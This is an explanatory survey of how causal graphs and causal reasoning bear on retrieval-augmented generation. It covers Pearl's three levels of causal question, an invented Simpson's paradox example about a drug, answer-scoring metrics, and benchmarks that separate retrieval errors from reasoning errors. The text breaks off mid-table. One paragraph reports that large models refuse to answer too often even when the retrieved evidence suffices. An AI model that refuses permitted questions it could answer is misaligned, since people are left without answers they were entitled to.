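# Causal reasoning over retrieved evidence: what causal graphs add to retrieval-augmented generation

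## Retrieval, causal graphs and what a causally coherent answer is

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds passages relevant to a question, and a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes an answer based on them. People use RAG for material that was not in the model's training data or has changed since, such as hospital guidelines, company filings or last month's papers. Readers can also check the answer against the retrieved passages.

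A model can retrieve the right documents and still give the wrong answer. For example, it can have one passage showing that doctors give a drug mostly to the sickest patients and another showing that treated patients die more often than untreated ones, and still conclude that the drug causes the deaths. *Beyond the Parameters* (Bansal and Agarwal, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts failures into a knowledge gap (the model's training never supplied the fact), a retrieval gap (the search missed the passage) and a reasoning gap (the answer gets causes wrong although the evidence is there). As a quantity, the reasoning gap is the shortfall in correct answers that remains when the model has all the evidence it needs.

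Several groups have tried to close the reasoning gap with causal graphs, which are maps of what causes what. In *CausalRAG* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025), for example, a model summarises causal paths before it answers. Bansal and Agarwal credit only systems of this kind with fully closing the gap, though they grade the evidence as medium and still limited in scale. Even a clear gain would be hard to interpret, because it could come from the causal arrows, from using any graph at all, or from giving the model better passages than the competing system does.

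### From documents to an answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. A program called an encoder turned each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects. A second encoder did the same for the question. The search multiplies the embeddings of a question q and a chunk d position by position and adds up the products to get a score s(q, d). It keeps the k chunks with the highest scores (k was 5 or 10 in training).

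In that first system, the model processed the question with one chunk at a time, then combined the probabilities it assigned to each answer. Current systems usually put the question and all k chunks into a single prompt, the text the model receives as input. This matters for causal questions because a model can combine facts from two passages only if both are in its prompt.

The recipe has otherwise changed little. *Structure Over Scale* (Saouda, Bale and colleagues, 2026) compares its system with a baseline that retrieves the five most similar chunks of 1,200 words. Neighbouring chunks share 200 words, so that less is lost where the text is cut. The model then reads up to 6,000 words, compared with the 500 or 1,000 that the 2020 system retrieved. Ordinary RAG, as in this baseline, picks passages by embedding similarity and uses no graph.

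Retrieval scores passages by how similar they are to the question in wording and topic, which is a decent but imperfect measure of usefulness. Wang and colleagues give the example of asking how an article defines AI. The search returns every definition the article cites, because they all resemble the question, but only the author's own definition answers it. Missing a useful passage does more harm to causal questions. A passage may contain the one fact that changes the answer but share so few words with the question that it ranks below the top k and isn't retrieved.

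### Graph RAG and causal graphs

Graph RAG tries to reach such passages another way. Before anyone asks a question, the system turns the collection into a graph, a set of items (nodes) joined by links (edges). In *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024), the Microsoft paper that made the approach popular, a language model reads each chunk and lists the entities in it and the relationships between them. For example, the model reads a made-up news item about a chipmaker and extracts the entities NeoChip and Quantum Systems, along with the relationship that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip from 2016 until NeoChip went public. Many systems then answer a question by finding the nodes that match it and following their links, which can lead to a passage that shares no words with the question.

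Even when the system retrieves from a graph, the model still reads text. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Causal Discovery in Cerebral Palsy* (Batool, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a general scheme in which the search returns entities, relations, paths or summaries from the graph, and the system writes them out as text for the prompt. Saouda and colleagues pass on only the original passages attached to the graph's links. So a graph mostly affects an answer by changing which words reach the model and how the system arranges them.

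In a causal graph, the nodes are variables or events and every link is an arrow from cause to effect, so a relationship such as "owned" would not count as a link. An arrow from smoking to lung cancer means that changing whether people smoke would change how many get lung cancer. Arrows can form a causal chain, in which A causes B and B causes C. A node with arrows to two others is a confounder, a common cause that makes the two vary together even if neither affects the other. Pearl (2018) points out in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that a graph's assumptions lie in its missing arrows, each of which amounts to a claim that one thing has no direct effect on another.

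In Pearl's tradition, a researcher draws the arrows in a causal graph from knowledge of the subject and tests them against data where the data allow it. In causal retrieval, a language model usually extracts the arrows from the documents, and "causal" has a looser meaning. *CausalRAG2* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for logical dependencies and sequences of events described in the text, and does not claim to discover causes from data. An arrow extracted this way can be false even if it accurately records what an author wrote.

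A causal arrow can also overstate what the author wrote. Scientific papers report associations, indirect effects and results that hold only under certain conditions, and Batool and colleagues note that none of these automatically justifies a direct arrow. Using more than 2,500 papers on walking in children with cerebral palsy, they asked a language model whether one clinical variable in each pair directly causes the other, and in which direction. They then compared the resulting arrows with two small graphs drawn by experts, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed arrows against false ones. Retrieval helped on the graph for energy use while walking, where the model scored 0.548 without papers and between 0.615 and 0.828 with them. The best of these scores came from RAPTOR, a method that retrieves passages and summaries of them and builds no graph of entities. On the graph for gait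 after surgery, the model scored 0.714 without papers, and all four retrieval methods did worse, scoring between 0.484 and 0.634. Two graphs are limited evidence, but the results suggest that more literature or more structure doesn't necessarily improve causal judgement.

### Three levels of causal question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels according to the information they require.

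Association is what you can learn about one thing by observing another, such as how likely a disease is given a symptom. It is written P(y | x), the probability of y among the cases where x holds, and you can estimate it from ordinary data.

Intervention is about what happens if somebody acts, as in "If I take aspirin, will my headache go away?" Pearl writes P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y when someone sets X to x. This can differ from P(y | x), the probability of y when X is observed to be x, because people who happen to take aspirin may differ from people who do not.

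Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if something had been different. An example is "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" The expression P(y_x | x′, y′) is the probability that the outcome would have been y if X had been x, given that X was actually x′ and the outcome was y′.

Information from a higher level can answer questions at a lower one, but not the other way around. Observation alone cannot show what an intervention would do without added causal assumptions. Experiments cannot settle the counterfactual either, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. The scheme remains in wide use, and *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) presents the levels as classes of increasingly demanding inference questions.

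A document can report the result of a randomised trial, which is information about an intervention, in one plain sentence. A model can use that sentence without doing any statistics, but it has to recognise whether each passage gives evidence about association, intervention or counterfactuals, and models make mistakes in doing so. In *CausalT5k*, a test set of 5,147 causal cases, Geng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) call it "rung collapse" when a question about intervention or counterfactuals is answered with evidence about association only.

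### An invented example: the drug that seems to kill

The numbers that follow are invented. A hospital has records of 2,000 patients with the same disease, half of whom received a drug.

| | Given the drug | Not given the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 120 of 800 died (15%) | 40 of 200 died (20%) |
| Mild cases | 5 of 200 died (2.5%) | 40 of 800 died (5%) |
| All patients | 125 of 1,000 died (12.5%) | 80 of 1,000 died (8%) |

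Patients on the drug die more often overall but less often within each severity group. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs here because doctors gave the drug mainly to severe cases, who were more likely to die anyway. In the causal graph, severity is a confounder, with one arrow to the drug and another to death.

To find what the drug does, compare like with like and then weight the groups by their share of all patients. Pearl gives the formula for a graph of exactly this shape:

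P(death | do(drug)) = Σ P(death | drug, severity) × P(severity), summed over severe and mild.

Of the 2,000 patients, 1,000 were severe cases, so each group gets a weight of one half. If everyone took the drug, the expected death rate would be ½ × 15% + ½ × 2.5% = 8.75%. If nobody took it, the rate would be ½ × 20% + ½ × 5% = 12.5%. The drug lowers the death rate by 3.75 percentage points.

That conclusion rests on the graph as much as on the table. Suppose instead that the doctors had recorded severity a week after treatment and that the drug was making mild cases severe. Severity would then be a step between the drug and death, and adjusting for it would hide the harm. The overall comparison (12.5% against 8%) would be the right one, provided the two sets of patients were alike to begin with. The table would look the same. Pearl makes the general point that data can neither confirm nor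 refute a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables, as this one has.

Suppose the hospital's documents spread these facts over three passages. The first gives the overall death rates. The second explains that doctors assess patients on arrival and give the drug mainly to severe cases, which made up 800 of the 1,000 treated patients and 200 of the 1,000 untreated. The third gives the death rates by severity. Someone asks, "Does the drug lower deaths?"

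Ordinary RAG will very likely retrieve the first passage, which is about the drug and about deaths. The passage on who gets the drug never mentions death, and it may rank below a paragraph on deaths from side effects and be left out if k is small. A model given only the overall rates can easily answer that the drug raises deaths. The missing passages contribute to this error, but so does the model's reasoning. Even from the first passage alone, a careful reader would conclude only that treated patients died more often, and would ask whether they were sicker to start with. Geng and colleagues reward this behaviour in their tests. A model gets credit for refusing to answer only if it names the missing information, so a vague remark that more research is needed gets no credit.

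The model can also fail by misreading the evidence when it has all three passages. It may quote the overall rates because they are the simplest figures and come first. It may average the two sets of rates. It may mention the confounder in passing but still conclude that the drug is dangerous. Better search won't fix these errors unless it also changes how the evidence is presented, for example by putting the passage on severity first or stating the causal graph's arrows explicitly.

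A system can retrieve every relevant passage and still be unable to answer a counterfactual question. Suppose a patient with a severe case took the drug and died, and a user asks whether the patient would have lived without it. Among severe cases, 15% die with the drug and 20% die without it. These rates are consistent with the drug saving 5 in 100 patients and killing nobody, in which case this patient would have died anyway. They are also consistent with the drug saving 20 in 100 and killing 15 others who would have lived without it, in which case this patient would have lived. The system should answer that the evidence does not settle the question.

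### What causal coherence is

An answer is causally coherent when its causal claims agree with the evidence on direction, intermediate steps, conditions and strength. In the drug example, severity leads to treatment, so an answer that blames the treatment for the severity gets the direction wrong. The intermediate step is the doctors' decision, which is needed to make sense of the overall figures. The evidence shows a benefit under specific conditions, in severe and mild cases at this hospital, so it doesn't support claims about a different disease, for example. The drug cuts the death rate by 5 percentage points in severe cases and 2.5 in mild ones, so "cures" overstates its effect.

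Causal coherence is easy to confuse with relevance, which only requires that an answer address the question. An answer such as "The drug raises deaths" can be relevant without being causally coherent.

An answer is factually correct if it agrees with the facts, however the model arrived at it. A model that saw only the overall death rates and answered "the drug lowers deaths" would be correct by luck or from memory, with no support in what it read. Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which none of the retrieved text contained the right answer. Higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model reasons better over its documents.

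Faithfulness to the text comes closest to causal coherence. An answer is faithful if the retrieved text supports each of its statements, taken one at a time. "Patients given the drug died more often than patients not given it" is faithful because it appears word for word in the first passage. But it would badly mislead someone deciding whether to use the drug, because of what it leaves out. Causal coherence is a property of the whole answer, including the inference that joins its sentences.

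An answer can be causally coherent with the retrieved documents and still be false, because the documents may be wrong about the world. In the hospital example, the coherent answer is false if staff recorded severity a week late and the second passage is wrong about that. A system could therefore give more coherent answers and still mislead people who search a poor collection.

### How researchers score answers

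No standard metric measures causal coherence directly, and researchers report scores for related qualities instead. Bansal and Agarwal list the lack of standard causal metrics among the field's open problems.

Token F1 compares the words of an answer with the words of a reference answer. Precision is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R). If the reference is "The drug lowers deaths", the answer "The drug raises deaths" shares three of its four words, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. The answer "Fewer patients die with it" is right but scores 0. Token F1 can therefore score an answer that reverses a causal claim above a correct paraphrase, so its scores need checking, although the problem is less clear-cut in long answers. Saouda and colleagues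 report a different F1, which breaks both answers into single facts and counts the matches. It makes up three quarters of their score for answer correctness, and embedding similarity makes up the rest.

Human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers mostly compare facts using an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers. LLM judges have biases, such as sensitivity to the order in which two answers appear. Wang, Liang and colleagues used Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as the judge for CausalRAG2, while Saouda and colleagues used GLM-4.7, so the two papers' scores are not directly comparable.

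The usual way to measure faithfulness comes from *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), which describes a widely used set of automatic measures. A model splits the answer into short statements and decides whether the retrieved text supports each one. Faithfulness is the fraction of statements that are supported. If the answer reads "12.5% of treated patients died, against 8% of untreated patients, so the drug raises deaths", a model that judges correctly would accept the two figures, reject the conclusion and return 2/3. Es and colleagues checked the method against human annotators on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages, and it agreed with them in 95% of comparisons. These comparisons were easy, however, because each compared an answer written from the page with one written without it, which is a much larger difference than a cause swapped with its effect.

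Two further measures assess the retrieved text. Context recall is the share of the gold evidence that the search found. Gold evidence is the set of passages that a benchmark marks as sufficient for the right answer. Many test sets lack such marks. For these, *Context Recall*, a page of the Ragas documentation, describes a method in which a judge splits the reference answer into claims and counts how many of them the retrieved text supports. For the drug, the reference might make four claims: the drug goes mainly to severe cases, severe cases die less often with it, mild cases die less often with it, and so it lowers deaths. With only the overall rates retrieved, recall is 0 of 4. Adding the passage on who gets the drug raises it to 1 of 4, and with all three passages it is 4 of 4. The documentation's own example is less strict. Its reference answer places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, the retrieved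 text is "Paris is the capital of France", and the score is 1.0, although the retrieved text does not mention the tower.

Context precision concerns distractors, which are retrieved passages that are on topic but do not help to answer the question. The version in Ragas' *Context Precision* takes each position in the ranking that holds a useful chunk, calculates the share of useful chunks down to that position, and averages these shares. With one useful chunk and one useless one, the score is 1.0 if the useful chunk comes first and 0.5 if it comes second. A distractor at the bottom of the list does not lower the score. Wang, Han and colleagues define the measure differently for CausalRAG. They count a retrieved passage as precise if it is causally related to the question, which builds the quality their system aims for into the measure.

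Some papers also measure answer relevance. A model generates questions that the answer might be responding to, and the score is the average similarity between those questions and the real one. Es and colleagues deliberately exclude factual accuracy from this score.

*ragR* (2026), which describes an evaluation package for the R programming language, argues that reporting several measures together helps to separate retrieval failures from generation failures. This works up to a point in the drug example. If the answer is wrong and context recall is 0, the search is probably at fault. If recall and precision are both 1.0 and the answer is still wrong, the model misread a complete set of evidence. But if the answer is the misleading sentence about treated patients dying more often, recall, precision and faithfulness are all 1.0, and answer relevance is probably high as well. Only a comparison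 with a reference answer that contains the causal claim would expose the error, and only if the judge notices that the claim is missing.

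## Models that hold the right evidence and still answer wrongly

A single accuracy score does not separate the retrieval gap from the reasoning gap. To measure the reasoning gap, researchers have to know which evidence the model received. Some give the model the evidence directly and skip retrieval. Others run retrieval as usual, then check which gold passages it returned.

### The same question under four conditions

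In *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the search step. Doctoral students at Chinese universities wrote questions based on theoretical papers from 2023 to 2025. For each question, they listed the concepts needed to solve it, such as theorems and formulas, and collected an average of 6.5 documents. Some of the documents contain the concepts, others are distractors, and none states the answer. The researchers tested 14 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, on the questions under four conditions.

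| Condition | What the model receives | Average of 14 models | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | The question | 55.9% | 65.8% | 64.2% | 49.3% |
| Concepts only | The question and the list of concepts | 75.4% | 83.8% | 80.9% | 72.4% |
| Related only | The question and the relevant documents | 62.9% | 71.4% | 68.3% | 52.0% |
| Full set | The question, the relevant documents and the distractors | 51.2% | 71.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

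Twelve of the 14 models did worse with the full set of documents than with none. The drop ranged from 0.3 points for Doubao 1.8 to 11.4 for Qwen3-Max. The other two, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, did better. Ying and colleagues think that a model given documents often drops a line of reasoning that would have worked from memory and then fails to build a sound one from the text.

Truncation is another possible explanation. Some models cannot take in very long inputs, so the researchers shortened long texts, by default to 30,000 characters, by deleting the middle. A theoretical paper can easily be longer than that. If the deleted part contained a needed theorem, the model never had the evidence, and the error counts toward the retrieval gap.

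The concepts-only condition largely avoids this problem because a list of concepts is short, but the models still got about a quarter of the questions wrong. That rate partly reflects how the writers chose the questions, since they generally kept a question only if a test model failed at least one of three attempts when given the concepts. They also required the test model to fail all three attempts without the concepts, so the 55.9% average when models saw only the question is surprising. The 14 models may know more than the screening models, or the LLM judge may have graded leniently.

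Ying and colleagues also checked which concepts five of the models applied in their written reasoning. The reasoning covered 28% of the required concepts with the question alone, with the related documents, and with the full set, but 69% with the list. These figures are rough because they come from one LLM judge, but they suggest that the documents hardly changed which concepts the models applied. A common error was to restate a procedure correctly and then apply a familiar shortcut, much as a model might mention severity in the drug example and still blame the drug.

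The list of concepts is the closest match in this experiment to what a causal graph might supply, because it gives the relevant pieces already extracted from the text. It raised the average score by 12.5 points over the relevant documents, even though it contained no causal links. A similar gain by a causal system over ordinary RAG may therefore come from the same kind of extraction.

### The case that search is the bottleneck

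Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, blame wrong answers on the search. They used 2,255 questions about 609 news articles, and each question needs two to four facts from different articles. Their system is ordinary RAG over 6,296 chunks of 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Before using a language model, they counted how often the top chunks contained the gold facts. They repeated part of the count on the 50 questions they later gave to the models.

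| Chunks retrieved | At least one gold fact, 2,255 questions | All gold facts, 2,255 questions | All gold facts, 50-question sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 8% | 14% |
| 10 | 82% | 19% | 28% |
| 25 | | | 44% |
| 50 | 98% | 57% | 58% |
| 100 | 100% | 71% | 64% |
| 200 | | | 90% |

Retrievers easily find something relevant but struggle to find everything relevant. On questions that require inference across articles, ten retrieved chunks included all the gold facts only 8% of the time.

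GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash then answered the 50 sample questions and cited the lines they relied on. With the top ten chunks, they got 60%, 48% and 44% right. They got 86%, 82% and 78% right in a control condition, where the prompt held every article with a gold fact plus 20 distractor articles, about 241,000 characters. Banerjee and colleagues point out that this comparison favours the control, because its prompt always included the right articles, while the search had to find them among all 609. They also ran a fairer comparison on scientific papers, in which both conditions drew on the same 11 papers per question. Five models scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the full papers than with the best retrieval method, but that test had only 38 answerable questions.

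Even in the news control, the models got 14% to 22% of the questions wrong when the prompt contained every needed article. This reasoning gap is smaller than the 26 to 34 points they lost by relying on the search. The paper's title is therefore fair for questions that need a few plain facts, at least with this search method. Banerjee and colleagues did not try reranking the results or combining embeddings with keyword search, and either might raise the coverage.

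The title's claim doesn't hold for the sandbox questions, which require a derivation in several steps. Some causal questions also require one, but others don't. A model may need only the right four passages to identify the events that led to a bankruptcy, but it may need all the passages and a calculation to determine whether a drug works.

### Separating the errors within one test

*VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both failures on the same questions. The questions are about tables, charts and complicated page layouts in real PDFs, and human annotators marked the "gold" pages that hold each answer. The models see images of either the gold pages alone or the three pages of the document that an image-based search ranks highest.

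The test has 1,039 questions, excluding those about charts, which come from single-page files. For 886 of them, the three retrieved pages included every gold page. On those questions, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points below their scores with the gold pages alone. When the search missed a gold page, they lost 35 to 39 points. Two older models lost much more even with every gold page in the prompt, with Gemini 2.5 Flash dropping 25.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropping 19.9. In 87% of these Gemini errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. The extra pages probably caused the errors, because the difference disappeared on the single-page charts, where both conditions supply the same page.

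So a page or two of irrelevant material now does little harm to the strongest models in this test. The sandbox results show a similar improvement within one model family. Adding distractors to the relevant documents lowered GPT-5.1's score by 9.9 points, but lowered that of its successor, GPT-5.2, by only 0.3. Progress is uneven, however, since Gemini 3 Pro lost 14.6 points in the same comparison.

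Distractors account for only part of the reasoning gap. Given only the gold pages, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best VELD-QA score, at 81.7%, and for 9.2% of the questions no model gave a full answer. Some of this shortfall comes from misreading images. When Sourati and colleagues added hand-typed copies of the tables to the gold pages, GPT-5.4's accuracy on table questions rose by 13.2 points, and its accuracy on tables from financial reports rose from 27.7% to 68.5%. VELD-QA doesn't isolate causal questions, so its scores don't measure the size of the gap for them. METER, which tests causal reasoning over a supplied text, measures it more directly.

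### Agents that search several times

Many current systems are agents, which search repeatedly, choose when to stop, and may not read the passages they retrieve. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) describes agents that retrieve relevant evidence and then answer from a snippet of it or without opening it. Its experiments on three sets of questions count these cases separately from wrong answers given after the agent had read at least some of the gold evidence. More reasoning effort alone did not guarantee that an agent read what it had found.

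An agent can also stop looking for something it still needs. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. The publisher was Frederick Douglass, but an agent may settle on William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the newspaper. It then spends its remaining searches on Nell's marriage, even though it could have retrieved the passages about Douglass.

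Wei and colleagues gave an agent running on GPT-4o-mini a checklist of open sub-questions and left its search engine unchanged. They tested it on 1,000 questions from MuSiQue, each of which requires combining two to four facts. Wrong answers with missing evidence fell from 382 to 234, but total wrong answers fell only from 551 to 533. Reasoning errors rose from 9% to 26% of the wrong answers, and refusals to answer rose from 7% to 13%. With a different embedding model, total wrong answers fell from 577 to 572.

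The fall in missing-evidence errors from 382 to 234 overstates how much evidence the checklist recovered. If the agent ticked off a sub-question before finding the gold passage, Wei and colleagues counted a reasoning error. Without a checklist, the same mistake usually counted as missing evidence. The total of 533 wrong answers is hard to reconcile with the paper's accuracy table, where the score of 50.2% implies 498. With either total, finding more evidence improved accuracy much less than the drop in missing evidence would suggest.

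Diehl and Lim (2026), in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, traced some of the remaining errors to the agent's earlier steps. Their agent collects passages while keeping notes on what it has concluded and what it still needs. When the search ends, the system discards the notes and any draft answer, then makes a fresh call to the same model with only the question and the original text of the passages. In a search over 5.23 million Wikipedia paragraphs, answers from the fresh call scored higher in token F1 than the agent's answers, by 21.2 points with GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.9 points with Claude Haiku 4.5.

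Many errors remain after a fresh call. Across three sets of 1,000 questions, the two models missed between 18% and 37% of all questions even though the agent had read every gold paragraph. Diehl and Lim counted only exact matches with the reference answer, so some of these misses are correct answers worded differently. They also reran the final call on questions for which the agent had missed a gold paragraph, this time supplying it. Even with complete evidence, only 26.8% of the answers matched the reference exactly, compared with 1.4% when they repeated the call without the missing text.

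### Earlier reasoning that conflicts with the evidence

Current models often write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. Evidence that arrives after the trace may contradict it. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) created such conflicts by editing the gold passages for questions so that the answers changed, for example by giving the comedian Jimmy Fallon a different birthplace. A model reasoned from one version of the passages, and the researchers then swapped in the other version and asked for the final answer.

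One experiment compared two ways of asking a model to answer when its old reasoning conflicts with the current evidence. The model either continued directly from the old reasoning or received a new request listing the question, the old reasoning and then the current evidence. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b followed the current evidence in 24.0% of the conflicts when it continued and in 78.0% with a new request. For Qwen3-14B, the figures were 14.1% and 60.1%. The order of the text explains much of this difference. When the new request put the evidence before the old reasoning, the rate fell by 31 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and 36 for Gemma4-E4B, but by only 7 for gpt-oss-20b.

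Instructing Qwen3-14B to check its reasoning against the evidence did not help, and it then followed the evidence in 12.9% of the conflicts. Restarting the reasoning raised the rate to 86.6% but generated about twice as much text. The study tested mostly small models, and the strongest current ones may do better. The one large model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, followed the current evidence in 58.4% of conflicts with a new request.

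Better evidence also helps more when the model gets it before it starts reasoning. On MuSiQue, Qwen3-8B matched the reference answer on 35.0% of questions with distractors present throughout, 39.5% with them removed only for the final answer, and 47.0% with them removed before reasoning began. A causal graph may therefore help more by selecting evidence before the model reasons than by correcting its answer afterward.

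Evidence can also conflict with what a model learned in training. Banerjee and colleagues hid two sentences in a long text, one stating that a character is vegan and the other that falafel contains minced lamb, and tested whether models would draw the conclusion that follows from the text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash mostly did. The open-weight GLM-5.2 answered 79% of questions correctly when the planted fact was true and 72% when it was false, while GPT-OSS-120B fell from 28% to 8%. A model that depends on what it learned in training will be least reliable when a document reports a surprising effect, and people often search in order to find such effects.

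### Correct answers that do not rest on the evidence

Banerjee and colleagues measured how often answers to the news questions were correct, and how often they were correct and also cited every gold line. In the control condition, with all the needed articles in the prompt, GPT-5 was correct on 86% of the questions and correct with full citations on 28%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% and 8%, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 78% and 28%. The gap between the two scores was 50 to 74 points for these models, and 43 to 59 points for three open-weight models tested on 200 questions.

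These gaps exaggerate how often the models ignored the evidence. A model fails the stricter test if it cites only two of three gold lines, or cites a different sentence that states the same fact. Citations are also text that the model writes, so it may cite lines that didn't influence its answer or omit lines that did.

The coverage figures give a check that does not depend on citations. With ten chunks, the search returned all the gold facts for 14 of the 50 sample questions, but GPT-5 answered 30 correctly, so at least 16 of its correct answers came without the complete gold evidence. GPT-5 may have known some of these answers, guessed others, or worked them out from part of the evidence. The annotators may also have marked facts as gold that weren't needed to answer the question.

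Models are especially likely to answer from memory when a test is built on public text. In the sandbox, the models answered more than half of the questions without seeing a document. VELD-QA is better protected, since no model scored above 21.4% from the question alone. Studies that credit a causal graph with higher accuracy should also report a question-only score. A stronger check is to edit the evidence, as Li and colleagues did, and see whether the answer changes with it.

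### Training a model to keep to its evidence

Some remedies need no graph. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) describes a simple statistical classifier trained on one layer of a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a prompt. The classifier could tell whether the retrieved evidence was sufficient, insufficient or contradictory in all 16 models tested, with accuracy of up to 91%. The models' own answers reflected this difference poorly, as small models tended to answer regardless and large ones to refuse too often. Using the classifier to decide when to answer cut the rate of false answers by up to 75% compared with the best prompt.

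Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, changed the model itself through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. For each training question, the model writes several answers, and the system scores each one:

reward = format + correctness + 2 × grounding

The format score is 1 if the answer has the required structure and 0 otherwise. Correctness measures agreement with the reference answer. For grounding, a separate model estimates the probability that each piece of evidence implies the answer's reasoning and the probability that it contradicts that reasoning. The system subtracts the second probability from the first, keeps the difference furthest from zero across all the evidence, and rescales it from between −1 and 1 to between 0 and 1. Answers that score above their group's average become more likely.

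Tamo and colleagues tested this on 1,000 hospital cases, where the model had to name heart conditions, and on 173 multiple-choice questions from the American bar exam. The table gives F1 over the model's first three diagnoses for the hospital cases and accuracy for the bar exam. The last column gives the share of correct answers that the evidence clearly supports. They call this faithfulness, but unlike the Ragas measure of the same name, it covers only correct answers.

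| Test and model | F1 or accuracy, before → after | Share of correct answers that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital, Llama-3.2-3B | 37.0 → 54.5 | 72.5% → 87.5% |
| Hospital, Llama-3.1-8B | 38.2 → 53.9 | 56.6% → 76.1% |
| Hospital, Gemma-3-12B | 46.5 → 49.3 | 56.3% → 65.9% |
| Hospital, Gemma-3-27B | 52.2 → 54.9 | 63.1% → 69.0% |
| Bar exam, Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3 → 60.7 | 32.8% → 67.6% |
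| Bar exam, Gemma-3-12B | 60.7 → 60.7 | 36.6% → 62.0% |

The bar exam accuracies have margins of error of about nine points, so the changes there could be due to chance. Support for correct answers can rise even when accuracy doesn't, most clearly in Gemma-3-12B. Its accuracy on the bar exam did not change, while the share of its correct answers that were supported rose from 37% to 62%.

When Tamo and colleagues removed the grounding reward, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on the hospital cases was 57.5, three points higher than with the reward. The gain in accuracy therefore came from the reward for correct answers. The grounding reward raised the average grounding score from 56.4 to 77.0.

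The improvement in grounding is probably smaller than the table's figures, because the model that supplied the reward also did the scoring. With an independent scorer, the share of correct answers that were supported rose by 1.0 to 15.5 points, depending on the model. The trained models have at most 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so it is unclear how much the method would help a model that already uses its evidence well.

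The grounding check has a more basic limit on causal questions, because it compares the reasoning with one piece of evidence at a time, along with some background on the case, and keeps only the strongest result. In the drug example, it would probably give a high score to the true but misleading statement that treated patients died more often, as Ragas faithfulness does.

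## Tests of causal reasoning over a supplied text

Some tests give a model a short text and ask what caused what, or what would have happened if something had been different. Because these tests have no search step, they are the most direct measure of the reasoning gap on causal questions, provided their answer keys are right.

### Three questions about one passage

*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains five-option multiple-choice questions about 4,145 passages from news and Wikipedia. The passages average 229 tokens, and each has three questions, one for each of Pearl's levels. Because all three questions use the same passage, a lower score at a higher level cannot come from a harder text.

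METER's levels are looser than Pearl's. Level 1 asks for a cause or effect that the passage states or implies, whereas Pearl's lowest level involves only association. Level 2 asks what would follow if someone took a new action, and Level 3 asks what would have followed if a past event had gone differently. None of the levels involves probabilities. In their survey of such tests, *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) warn that an "intervention" in these tests is an action described in words, not a change to the process that produced a dataset.

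The researchers started from four older datasets in which annotators had marked causes and their effects. Where the marks covered only single words, such as "impact" and "destroyed", Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded them into descriptions of events. To remove pairs that a model might link without the passage, the researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and a large Qwen3 model on each pair alone. They kept a pair only if none of the three models found a causal link. This check, a length filter and a human review together removed more than 90% of the pairs.

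At Level 1, the correct option is the marked cause or effect. At Levels 2 and 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro invented the hypothetical and wrote the correct option. It also wrote four wrong options for every question, each with a different flaw. Annotators then edited the results and discarded inadequate ones.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers when models saw no solved examples. Guessing would score 20%.

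| | Level 1: stated causes | Level 2: interventions | Level 3: counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0 | 78.1 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9 | 78.0 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.3 | 71.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.0 | 53.5 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.5 | 31.3 | 25.9 |

The human figures come from five students who answered a sample of 100 items. The best models nearly match them at Level 1 but trail by about 18 points at Level 3. Finding a stated cause, as Level 1 requires, doesn't take a large model, since Qwen3 does as well with 4 billion parameters as with 32 billion. At Levels 2 and 3, the larger version is 18 points ahead. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025 and have stronger successors, so the gap between models and people may be smaller now.

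### Which wrong answers models choose

Because each wrong option has a known flaw, Li and colleagues could sort the errors by flaw. The table breaks down Gemini 3 Flash's errors by type at each level. A model picking at random among the wrong options would choose each type 25% of the time.

| Type of wrong option | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
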